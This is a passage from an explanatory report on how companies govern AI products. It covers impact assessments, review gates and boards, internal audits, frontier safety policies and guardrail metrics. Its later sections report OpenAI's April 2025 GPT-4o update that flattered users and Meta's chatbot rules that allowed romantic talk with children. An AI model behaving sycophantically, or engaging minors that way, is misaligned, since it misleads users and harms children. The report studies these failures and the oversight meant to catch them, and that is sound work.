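| **Mitigation** | Find which criteria produce the gap, remove those unrelated to the job, and test again |
| **Remaining risk** | To be filled in after the second test, with numbers of people as well as the ratio |
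| **Owner** | A named product manager who has the authority to switch the filter off |
| **Revision** | Three months after release, and before any use for another kind of job |

Microsoft's form has a trigger for life opportunities, which covers employment, so the team would have to report this filter, whereas Atlassian's team would choose a colour.

Say the engineers find that the filter marks people down for gaps in their work history, which are more common in group B and have little to do with running a shop. They remove that criterion, and in the second test group B's pass rate rises to 25% while group A's stays at 30%. The ratio is now 0.83, above the benchmark, but 500 fewer people from group B still advance. The team would have to record this shortfall as a remaining risk and explain why they accept it. They could also ask recruiters to read a sample of the rejected applications, let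 more people through, or stop using the filter.

Other changes would improve the ratio without helping anyone. If the team made the original filter stricter for group A alone, so that it passed 26.25% of them, the ratio would reach 0.80, but 375 fewer people from group A would pass and no more from group B. American law has also forbidden employers since 1991 to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for people of different races or sexes.

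The ratio doesn't show whether the people the filter passes do the job better than the people it rejects, which is central to whether the employer can justify the gap. It can't separate a flaw in the filter from a difference in who applied, and it leaves out people whom the job advertisement had already put off. It also doesn't account for sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, 30 and 21 passes would give the same 0.70, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but with 10,000 in each group, chance could not plausibly explain it.

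Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an "impact" is something assessors construct so that an institution can evaluate a harm, and that it can diverge from the harm itself. Here the impact is a ratio of 0.70, while the harm might be another two months without wages. A team that focuses on the ratio may stop thinking about the wages people lose.

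### Testing tools that help teams foresee harm

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) report the most careful test of such a tool in *Farsight*. They began with ten Google employees who wrote prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts, but none of the six without it said so. The ten helped design Farsight, which works inside the software where people write their prompts. It finds news reports of similar AI systems going wrong and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, people affected and harms. The developer can edit, delete or add to these suggestions.

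Wang and colleagues then tested Farsight on 42 other Google employees. Each spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. Each was then randomly assigned Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide to help them examine a program that detects abusive text. The guide combined Microsoft's older harm-modelling questions with a list of 20 types of harm. Finally, they listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, without any help. In this last task, people who had used Farsight named an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first, and Farsight Lite users named 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide named 0.14 fewer.

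Before using the tools, most participants began by thinking about technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using any of the three, more of them began with who would use the feature and for what. One participant moved from "protecting the AI company" to considering its users.

To compare the quality of the harms as well as their number, seven raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which tool had produced it. They found no significant difference between the tools. But the raters, including four of the study's authors, hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. One rater strongly disagreed that a wrong summary was likely to damage a journalist's reputation, and another strongly agreed. Ratings this inconsistent could have hidden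 a real difference in quality. The raters all had experience in responsible AI, and a product team scoring its own system would probably do no better, which is a reason for caution about likelihood and severity scores in general.

The study has other limits. Participants did the final task minutes after using Farsight, so nobody knows whether the habit lasted, and they all worked for one company. Several complained that Farsight left them with a list of harms and no idea what to do about them. One feared that the tool would use up people's "empathy quota".

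Bogucka and colleagues (2024) focused instead on the finished document in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*. They developed their template over several rounds with 14 practitioners and six compliance experts, drawing on the EU's AI Act and on American and international guidance. They then completed it for an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. Eight practitioners from that company and five compliance experts judged that the report contained what an assessment needs, and could imagine using the template at the design stage as well. These judgments are evidence that experts find the report informative, but not that a team filling in the template would notice harms it would otherwise have missed.

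*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, describes an "abundance" of impact assessment templates, as well as newer tools that use a language model to generate examples of harm. *Privy* (2025) tested whether a language model could also help write privacy assessments. Of the 24 practitioners in the study, half completed an assessment with the model's help and half used a plain template. Privacy experts rated the model-assisted assessments higher, but the two groups gave their tools similarly good ratings for usefulness, so users' satisfaction seems to be a poor guide to the quality of their assessments. One participant who was not a privacy specialist said the model's examples had helped, so some learning probably took place.

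Researchers have since turned to how much of the work a model should do. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) covers the timing and form of that help, while *PIA-Bench* (2026) is a step towards automating privacy assessments. Automation would save time, and a model may well identify people whom a tired team forgets. But Wang and colleagues point out that a language model carries biases from its training data and could steer a team towards some harms and away from others. A model can also fill in a form with fluent, plausible text that nobody on the team has thought about, which is harder to spot than an empty or careless form.

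### Why a completed form may change nothing

A team that fills in the form after settling the design can do little with the answers. Once the retailer has trained its filter and told its stores when to expect it, the easiest response to any harm is a warning in the manual. This is why Microsoft requires teams to assess a system early and get the necessary approvals before development begins. Atlassian lets teams start building first, but tells them they will be more objective and have less to redo if they complete the assessment before building.

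Early assessment also has a drawback, because there is nothing to measure yet. The 900 missing applicants became apparent only once there was a working filter to test. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when its effects are hardest to know. A single assessment, whether early or late, is therefore not enough, and a firm rule for reopening it probably matters more than the exact starting date.

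Teams also tend to imagine harms to people like themselves. One Farsight participant admitted to starting from "a very American-centric point of view" and not having thought of a government using the system to monitor phones. Prompts can remind a team that bystanders exist, but they can't show what a bystander's life is like. Microsoft's guide lists stakeholder conversations and focus groups as evidence that a system suits its purpose, but its exercise for identifying harms is a brainstorm within the team. Atlassian asks how a team will include people whose views are missing, but if the team can't include them, it only asks how the team will consider their needs. The obvious remedy is to pay some of the people affected to take part while the design can still change.

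Teams can easily dismiss speculative harms. When Farsight generated a scenario in which scammers used a mathematics tutor to explain complicated investments to their victims, some participants found it relevant and others thought it unrealistic. One liked being able to remove anything "totally bonkers". Some filtering is reasonable, because a team that pursues every far-fetched idea will have less time for likely ones, and people who receive too many warnings stop responding to them. But the people deciding what is far-fetched are also under pressure to meet a launch date. A team could keep its rejected harms in the document with a reason beside each, so that a reviewer can disagree. This would add only a few lines, and after an incident the team could check whether anyone had raised the problem.

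Teams can also fill in an assessment form without thinking hard about it. In *Our No BS Guide to Responsible AI Governance* (2025), Atlassian describes trying to prevent this. It first asked for reviews of all kinds of AI uses regardless of risk, then concentrated on the riskier ones. It also kept rewriting questions that drew box-ticking answers, and shortened the form after feedback from teams. But teams still fill it in by themselves and rate their own work, which the company calls "an inherently subjective task". Microsoft's minimum check before sign-off is that the form is complete, which doesn't show how carefully the team thought about its answers.

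Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the fullest account of why this happens. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) considers what would follow if a law required companies to assess their algorithms. The law would aim to make companies think about social effects early and reduce them, and document their decisions so that others could hold them to account and lawmakers could learn from the record. Selbst argues that regulators must leave companies a good deal of discretion, because only the people who build a system have the knowledge to assess it, and that companies will use this discretion as they do elsewhere, to protect profits and avoid liability.

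Selbst concludes that the first aim will be hard to achieve in the short term. He is more hopeful about the second, because regulators can learn something from even an incomplete record, and a duty to keep records may slowly change what engineers regard as normal work. But some company lawyers prefer not to know about problems because they fear liability, and that fear could also leave the record least complete where a regulator most needs it. Selbst would presumably reply that an incomplete record is still better than none, which is true as long as nobody treats it as complete.

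He advises fitting the duty to the way companies already build software. Development has natural "pause points" when a team stops to take stock, and a regulator can ask for information then without adding a new procedure. Documents that engineers already know how to write will meet less resistance than a lawyer's questionnaire. Some companies have moved in this direction on their own. Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template*, an undated form for engineers, opens with a warning that the assessment can't certify a system as safe or fair. One of its stated purposes is to produce backlog items, the entries on a software team's list of upcoming tasks. A harm on that list is more likely to reach an engineer than one in a separate document, although it still competes with every other item there. Whether the team addresses it depends on who prioritizes the list and whether anyone can hold back the release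 until the work is done.

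## Review gates: who can stop or change a release

A review gate is a point in development that a project may not pass until named people have approved it. Reviewers use an impact assessment to learn what could go wrong, and they can hold the project back until the team has dealt with those risks. Companies differ in which systems they review, what the reviewers check, and who can overrule them.

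### From registration to re-review

Suppose the retailer with the hiring filter sets up a review gate. The product team registers the filter in a company-wide inventory, giving its purpose, its owner and the planned release date. Reviewers can't examine a project they don't know about, so the company has to make registration hard to skip, for example by refusing to connect unregistered software to its recruitment system.

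The team then answers a few questions that put the filter in a risk tier. A program that suggests meeting rooms might get a light review, in which the team works through a standard list of requirements alone. A program that affects who gets a job should get a full review. Teams in a hurry have a reason to seek the light tier, so the questions should be about facts, such as whether the output affects hiring, rather than the team's opinion of the risk. Someone outside the team should also check a sample of the answers.

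In a full review, specialists read the assessment, question the team and ask for more tests. They need a written standard for judging the results. If the retailer has made the four-fifths benchmark its rule, the filter's original ratio of 0.70 fails and the team can see why. Without a rule, the reviewers have only their own opinion against the team's. The review also needs to happen early enough for the team to fix any problems before launch.

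The reviewers approve the filter, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a second test after three months. Conditions are easy to forget, so somebody has to check that they are met and be able to switch the filter off if they aren't. The reviewers should also work outside the product team's chain of command. If the executive who promised the launch date also decides a reviewer's promotion, the reviewer risks that promotion by refusing.

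Teams that disagree with a decision and reviewers who have been overruled by a manager should both be able to appeal to someone more senior. The company needs to record who made the final decision and why. Executives will probably overrule reviewers less often if they have to sign a written reason, and after an incident the company can use the record to find out what it knew at the time.

Approval can't be permanent, because the system and its uses change. The supplier of the filter's language model may suddenly replace the model, or store managers may start using the scores to decide promotions. The company therefore needs a list of changes that reopen the review, including changes made outside the product team.

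### How Microsoft and Google review releases

Microsoft has described how this works in its own IT division, which had more than 80 AI projects under way. Engineers register a new system in an online portal during the design phase and name the "responsible AI champion" who will review it. Some answers trigger extra requirements, for example if the team plans to publish the tool outside the company. Before release, the team files a longer assessment covering the system's data, its possible harms and what the team has done about them. If the system uses generative AI or has a sensitive use, experts from the central Office of Responsible AI and from security, privacy and other teams also review it. A system can go live once it has cleared all requirements and reviews.

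The champion works in the same division as the product team, so the champion is easy to reach and likely to understand the product. But a project that doesn't trigger a central review may have no reviewer from outside that division. The central office is more independent and, according to Microsoft, reports into the board of directors.

Microsoft doesn't send every case to its central experts for a full review because there are too many. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. To sort them, the company now has employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software then sends them the requirements that fit their system. Microsoft also added quality checks on the sorting.

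In the same period, Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme, which handles systems that meet one of the three triggers on the company's assessment form, took more than 450 cases. It has handled just over 1,900 since 2019, so almost a quarter of them came in one year. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

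One of these cases was Copilot Health, a chatbot service that draws on users' medical records and data from wearable devices. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks, that the chatbot might rely on poor sources and that it might answer without knowing enough about the person. Someone who asks about a sore calf, for example, may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which could point to something more serious. The team designed the service to ask follow-up questions and to favour sources that met a published standard of credibility. More than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it, and Microsoft opened it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

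In another case, the reviewers looked at Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings on a user's behalf. It asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft released it to early users in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

Both products have features that respond to how people would use them. But Microsoft chose and wrote the case studies, and they don't separate the changes that reviewers required from those the product team would have made anyway. Its account of the release reviews also doesn't break the totals down into approvals, conditional approvals and refusals. Microsoft does seem to refuse some projects, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it declined to build and deploy certain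 AI applications. Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret, because teams may drop or redesign a weak project before they submit it. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers set conditions and how often teams met them.

Google reviews models separately from the products built on them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through central expert risk reviews and several forums of their own. The division makes sense because a model that is harmless in a spreadsheet may not be harmless as a teenager's confidant. But a problem could be missed if each group of reviewers expects the other to deal with it. Google describes these reviews only briefly and doesn't say who sits on the forums, how many cases they review or on what grounds they can refuse one.

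### Eight review boards

Boards in less prominent organisations are easier to compare because researchers have interviewed people who work with them. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who build, use, evaluate or study AI. Eight worked in organisations with a board that reviews algorithms: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

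Five of the eight boards could decide whether a project went ahead. One decided by majority vote, one required a unanimous vote, one left the decision to its co-chairs, and the two finance boards worked by consensus. The technology board, the government board and one of the health boards had no power to decide. Several interviewees saw enforcement as a major problem, especially where the board could only advise.

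The finance boards reviewed every model, in more depth when the risk was higher. Their members were model risk officers, who already reviewed models as part of their job. Banks have long had staff who check the models used for lending and trading, so they could add AI to an existing procedure. Ten of the 17 interviewees named fit with existing procedures as a condition of success, more than named any other condition. Five other boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely reviews from people whose main job was something else.

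Approval times varied widely. At one finance organisation, a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, a tool for use with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A year may be reasonable for software that influences treatment, but a company that replaces its chatbot's model every few months could not use the same timetable. One board originally required every developer to present a report in person, but switched to written reviews because the meetings became too hard to schedule.

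Some organisations gave the decision to one person, such as a chief AI officer, either instead of a board or alongside one. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear responsibility. They also worried that one person would know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest, and that the arrangement would collapse when that person left.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their interviews show that people who work with boards tend to prefer them to the alternatives, but they don't show that the boards prevented harm. Almost nobody could say what success would look like. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but these counts would rise even if the board approved everything. Two interviewees wanted to count the mistakes reviewers caught before release. That would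 be a better measure, though even a good board would catch few mistakes if the development team was careful.

### Auditing a product before launch

A board that reads only what the product team has written depends on the team to notice its own mistakes. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a separate team of employees examine the product itself before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Their method borrows from aviation, medicine and finance, and they illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has one client who wants a photo booth camera that takes a picture when people smile, and another who wants a program that flags children who may be at risk of abuse.

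The audit has five stages, beginning with **scoping**. The auditors find out what the product is for, which of the company's principles apply and how similar products have turned out. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups. They do very little work on the software itself at this stage. The worst likely result for the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, while a mistake with the screening program could separate a family or leave a child in danger.

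During **mapping**, the auditors work out who built each part and interview the engineers about decisions that may not be documented. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The smile detector might fail for autistic people or for those from cultures where people don't smile in photographs.

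In the third stage, **artifact collection**, the auditors gather the project's records. These include a datasheet on where the training data came from and a model card, which describes the model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups. If records are missing, the auditors can require the product team to write them. The datasheet for the smile detector would show that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under, so the auditors would know to test the detector on older people.

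In the **testing** stage, the auditors try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed. For example, they might give the screening program invented family profiles to see whether it treats poverty or race as a sign of abuse. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low by likelihood and severity.

In the **reflection** stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a repair plan. The photo booth company could retrain its model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off by default. The consultancy could then approve the product. It might suspend or cancel the screening program. All the documents go into a history file, modelled on the one American law requires for medical devices, so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

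Raji and colleagues have published the most complete plan for finding problems from inside a company, but its cases are invented, so they can't show how a real product team would react. The plan also leaves open how a company should choose which products to audit, and how much worse a product may work for one group before it fails the audit. In aviation, critical systems may fail at most once in a billion hours of use. An AI auditor has no comparable limit for judging a detector that misses 4% of young people's smiles and 9% of older people's.

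The paper acknowledges that internal auditors also share an interest with the company they audit. Their report informs the company's leaders, who still decide whether to launch. Such an audit can provide evidence for a review gate, but the company must separately decide whether a bad result blocks the release.

### Thresholds for catastrophe

The developers of the most capable models have another kind of gate. They publish rules, set in advance, that require certain safeguards before they go further with a model that can do certain dangerous things. These rules resemble the written standard that most review boards lack, but they cover only extreme harms.

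Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

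Anthropic says the policy changed what its engineers built. The policy required stronger protections for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, so Anthropic developed programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It turned on the full set of protections in May 2025. This account is credible because it is specific about both the requirement and the product, although outsiders cannot know what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

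On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment to pause with a narrower set of promises. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests for biological knowledge, but passing didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. Second, the American government had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the protections planned for later levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

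The new policy adds the argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if the company clearly leads its competitors, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

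The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Their complaint has force, because a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and the competition that now creates that disadvantage was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic could fairly answer that it changed the rule openly and before reaching the higher levels, when it could have kept the promise in name by defining those levels so that they were easy to meet. Still, the company that wrote the rule could also rewrite it, which matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on a voluntary gate. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July, and changed one of the weapons thresholds in May.

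Anthropic's current policy relies more on disclosure than on stopping development or release. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any resulting plans for development or release. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve the decision. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy.

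These provisions create a good record and give more people a chance to object. They are less effective at stopping or changing a release, because in ordinary cases the person with the final say also runs the business. The written standard has also become looser. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, and it admits that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument is.

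OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can improve itself. A model rated "High" must have sufficient safeguards before release, and a model rated "Critical" must also have them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required it to halt development of such a model until it had. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee.

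OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in August 2026. Under the 2025 text, that rating requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, not a permanent ban on building or selling a model. The company itself then judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

In its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft still promises in writing, with no other conditions, to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk from its most capable models that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate". That promise won't be tested until keeping it conflicts with Microsoft's interests.

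| Gate | What goes through it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Sensitive Uses | Systems that could seriously affect life opportunities, safety or human rights | Central office reviews; the system must clear the review before release |
| Google: Launch Review | New models | A forum at Google DeepMind |
| Finance boards in Hadley and colleagues | Every model, in more depth if the risk is higher | Model risk officers, by consensus |
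| Anthropic: Risk Reports | All released models and some internal ones, every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Models that may reach a dangerous level of capability | Company leaders, on the advice of a safety group |

Capability thresholds are a poor tool for everyday harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns through its usage rules and its research on social effects. A chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier would not cross any threshold. OpenAI's original 2023 framework included persuasion, the category closest to what ordinary users experience, but the company removed it in April 2025 and left the subject to its other policies.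 Ten days later, it finished rolling out a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, though a test of persuasive power might well have missed this.

Other companies have moved a little in the opposite direction. Google has added a threshold for models that could systematically manipulate users, but only where someone might misuse this ability to cause harm on a severe scale. Microsoft's new Sensitive Interactions Policy deals more with everyday use. It requires product teams to take steps against human-like behaviour in chatbots and to help users avoid "emotional entanglement", with stronger protection for young people. This policy is part of Microsoft's general rules for AI products, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the counterpart to the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, applies only to highly capable models.

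### Meta's faster reviews and its chatbot rules

Two cases at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, show how a gate can fail even in a company with many reviewers. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had assessed almost all new features for risks such as privacy breaches, harm to minors and misinformation. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the requirements to meet before launch.

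Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complicated issues, and that it checked the automated decisions. This is a reasonable case for automation, since reviewers who spend less time on minor changes, such as a button's colour, have more time for riskier ones, such as a feature that lets strangers contact children. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Former employees objected that product managers are not privacy experts, that the company judges them on how quickly they launch, and that earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking.

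The dispute is mainly about how projects are sorted into tiers. When software approves nine projects in ten, a wrong answer on the questionnaire may mean that nobody looks at a project, whereas a person reviewing it might catch the mistake. Meta could settle much of the argument by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals and publishing how often they disagreed. In October 2025 it cut jobs in its risk organisation, and Business Insider reported that the company had told staff it needed fewer of them because of automation. The cuts weaken the idea that automation was meant to free reviewers for harder cases, though they don't prove that the reviews got worse.

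Meta had reviewers, but they approved a bad standard. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, and so had the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

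This gate had much of what a gate needs, including a detailed written standard and approval from several departments. But the standard allowed chatbot behaviour that almost any parent would reject, so a reviewer who followed it would have passed that behaviour, however long the review took. Child psychologists or parents with no stake in the product might have caught the problem if they had reviewed the standard itself. Publishing the standard would probably have worked too, since Meta withdrew the passages as soon as a journalist had seen them.

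Meta announced later that month that it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. Meta could have taken these steps before launch.

### Early or late, veto or advice

A project is easiest to stop at an early gate. The consultancy in the example by Raji and colleagues could turn down the child abuse screening program before anyone had written code, promised a date or hired staff. But early reviewers have nothing to measure. Late reviewers have test results, but by then the project is harder to stop because a team has worked on it for months and the sales department has told customers when to expect the product.

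Most of the better designs therefore use more than one gate. Some boards in the study by Hadley and colleagues reviewed projects at several checkpoints and sent the developers comments each time. Microsoft's teams register a system during design and go through the larger review before release. In 2025, the company set up a programme to advise teams working on capabilities that its rules don't yet cover, such as a chatbot's long-term memory of its users.

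A limited release can act as a further gate, as it did for Copilot Cowork during the three months before its general release. It produces evidence that laboratory tests can't, because real users do things that testers don't think of, but it also exposes those users to whatever the tests missed. The company should decide before the limited release which results would stop a wider one. If it waits until it has the results, the people who want to launch can argue that any result is good enough.

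The choice between a veto and advice is harder because it affects what reviewers hear. A product team may be more willing to share its doubts with advisers than with a board that can stop its project. Reviewers with a veto also get blamed for delays, and they might lose the veto if they use it often. Thirteen of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said colleagues saw responsible AI work as costing money because it slowed development.

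A manager under pressure can ignore reviewers' advice. A company can get most of the benefits of both advice and a veto by letting the reviewers' refusal stand unless one named senior executive overrules it in writing. Reviewers can then hold up a release without having to win the argument, and the company can still launch when it has a good reason. This seems right for systems that affect people's health, income or liberty, but advice is enough for a tool that books meeting rooms.

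No study has compared companies whose reviewers have a veto with similar companies whose reviewers don't, so the argument for a veto relies on reasoning and on interviewees' complaints about boards that lack power. Reviewers with a veto also need to know when to use it. A bank's risk officers can compare a model's errors with a limit the bank has already set, but the reviewers of a companion chatbot have no agreed limit for how dependent its users may become. Unless someone measures dependence, they can't tell whether a new version makes users more dependent.

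## Metrics: making human outcomes count in engineering decisions

Product teams already have a standard way to measure how a change affects users. They randomly give some users the current version and others the new one, then compare the two groups on a target metric, such as the share of people who return the following week. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be a fluke almost certainly comes from the change.

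A team that runs many of these A/B tests soon learns what raises its target but learns nothing about outcomes the tests don't measure. This puts responsible-AI staff at a disadvantage, because their results are hard to quantify and, as *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* reports, their companies reward people by metrics. They can try to get a human outcome added to the tests.

### Guardrail metrics

A guardrail metric must not worsen by more than a set margin, however much the target metric improves. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe how Spotify uses guardrails in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. Spotify ships a change only if at least one target metric improves significantly, every guardrail stays within its margin, no metric worsens significantly, and the experiment passes validity checks. A team trying to increase music listening time might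 use podcast listening time as a guardrail, so that music doesn't gain at the expense of podcasts.

To check a guardrail, the team calculates a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. Suppose the margin is a loss of 1%. A change whose interval runs from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 0.4% passes. A change whose interval runs from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 1.2% fails, even though the midpoint is the same, because the team can't rule out a loss of more than 1%.

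This rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to ship. Under a weaker rule, a team would look for significant evidence of harm and ship if it found none, so almost anything would pass a test with too few people.

The strict rule also makes harmless changes harder to clear as guardrails are added. If a test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change on one guardrail, its chance of clearing the change on ten unrelated guardrails is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore calculate larger samples for tests with more guardrails, which gives product teams a legitimate reason to resist a long list of them.

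A company can also use a failed guardrail to start a discussion instead of automatically stopping a release. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes a system at Airbnb that flagged about 25 experiments a month for the affected teams to review. The teams eventually stopped about five of those. At Spotify, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the mobile home screen in 2025 using a standard set of guardrails, which makes it harder for a team to choose only convenient ones.

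Most guardrails in these accounts protect the business or the software by tracking measures such as revenue, loading times and crashes. Spotify also suggests tracking how many users contact customer support or uninstall the app. These counts would reveal some unhappy users, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot is unlikely to uninstall it.

### Why an ordinary test misses a rare harm

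Suppose a team wants to know whether a new chatbot raises the share of users who return the following week from 50% to 50.5%. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for how many people each group needs. For an outcome that either happens to a person or doesn't, it becomes:

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the share of people who experience the outcome, and d is the change the team wants to detect. The number 16 reflects two conventions. The test should give a false alarm only 5% of the time when the new version makes no difference (5% significance), and it should detect a real difference of d 80% of the time (80% power).

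Now suppose the new version also raises the share of users who suffer some serious harm from 0.10% to 0.11%.

| | Return visits | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate with current version** | 50% | 0.10% |
| **Rate with new version** | 50.5% | 0.11% |
| **Calculation** | 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.005² | 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 ÷ 0.0001² |
| **People needed in each group** | 160,000 | About 1.6 million |
| **Effect among 100 million users** | 500,000 more return | 10,000 more suffer harm |

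A team interested in return visits would reasonably stop at 160,000 people per group. It would expect about 160 cases of harm in one group and 176 in the other, a gap that chance alone would match or exceed more than a third of the time. The test would detect the harm only about 14% of the time, so the team would usually see more return visits, find no significant evidence of harm, and ship the change.

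The strict rule has the opposite problem, because it would reject too many harmless versions. With a margin of 0.01 percentage points, a test of this size would fail a harmless version about six times out of seven. To pass harmless versions 80% of the time, the team would need a margin of about 0.03 points, which would allow about 30,000 more people to be harmed among 100 million users. A dashboard can therefore show that a guardrail for a rare harm was met even when a new version harms thousands more people.

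A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a larger test, but a start-up can't. A larger test also exposes more people to the harm. With 1.6 million users on the harmful version, about 160 more would suffer it during the test. Alternatively, the company could keep a small group on the old version and collect evidence for months after the release.

The team could also measure a more common warning sign. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes only about 160,000 people per group, the same number as the test for return visits. The share of conversations in which a chatbot encourages someone to cut off their family might be such a sign, but the team would need evidence that this encouragement leads to harm.

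### How GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery when it released its sycophantic update in April 2025. The flattery affected ordinary conversations, so even a small test would probably have revealed it.

Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. Its engineers often test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one update. In April they combined new ways of using feedback, more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users, among other things. OpenAI later found that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

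The update passed an A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. All three roughly show whether users like a model. The clicks were also used to train the model, so a good score partly showed that the training had worked.

Nobody had asked the expert testers to look specifically for sycophancy, which may help explain why their unease stayed vague. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

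About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. When OpenAI withdrew the update, the full reversal took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not help with dependence, because a person who has come to rely on a chatbot for all their emotional support may be very satisfied with it.

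In its second account, published on May 2, OpenAI announced a more useful change. It said hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measures or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned a trial stage in which volunteer users would give feedback before a launch.

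### Counting conversations about distress

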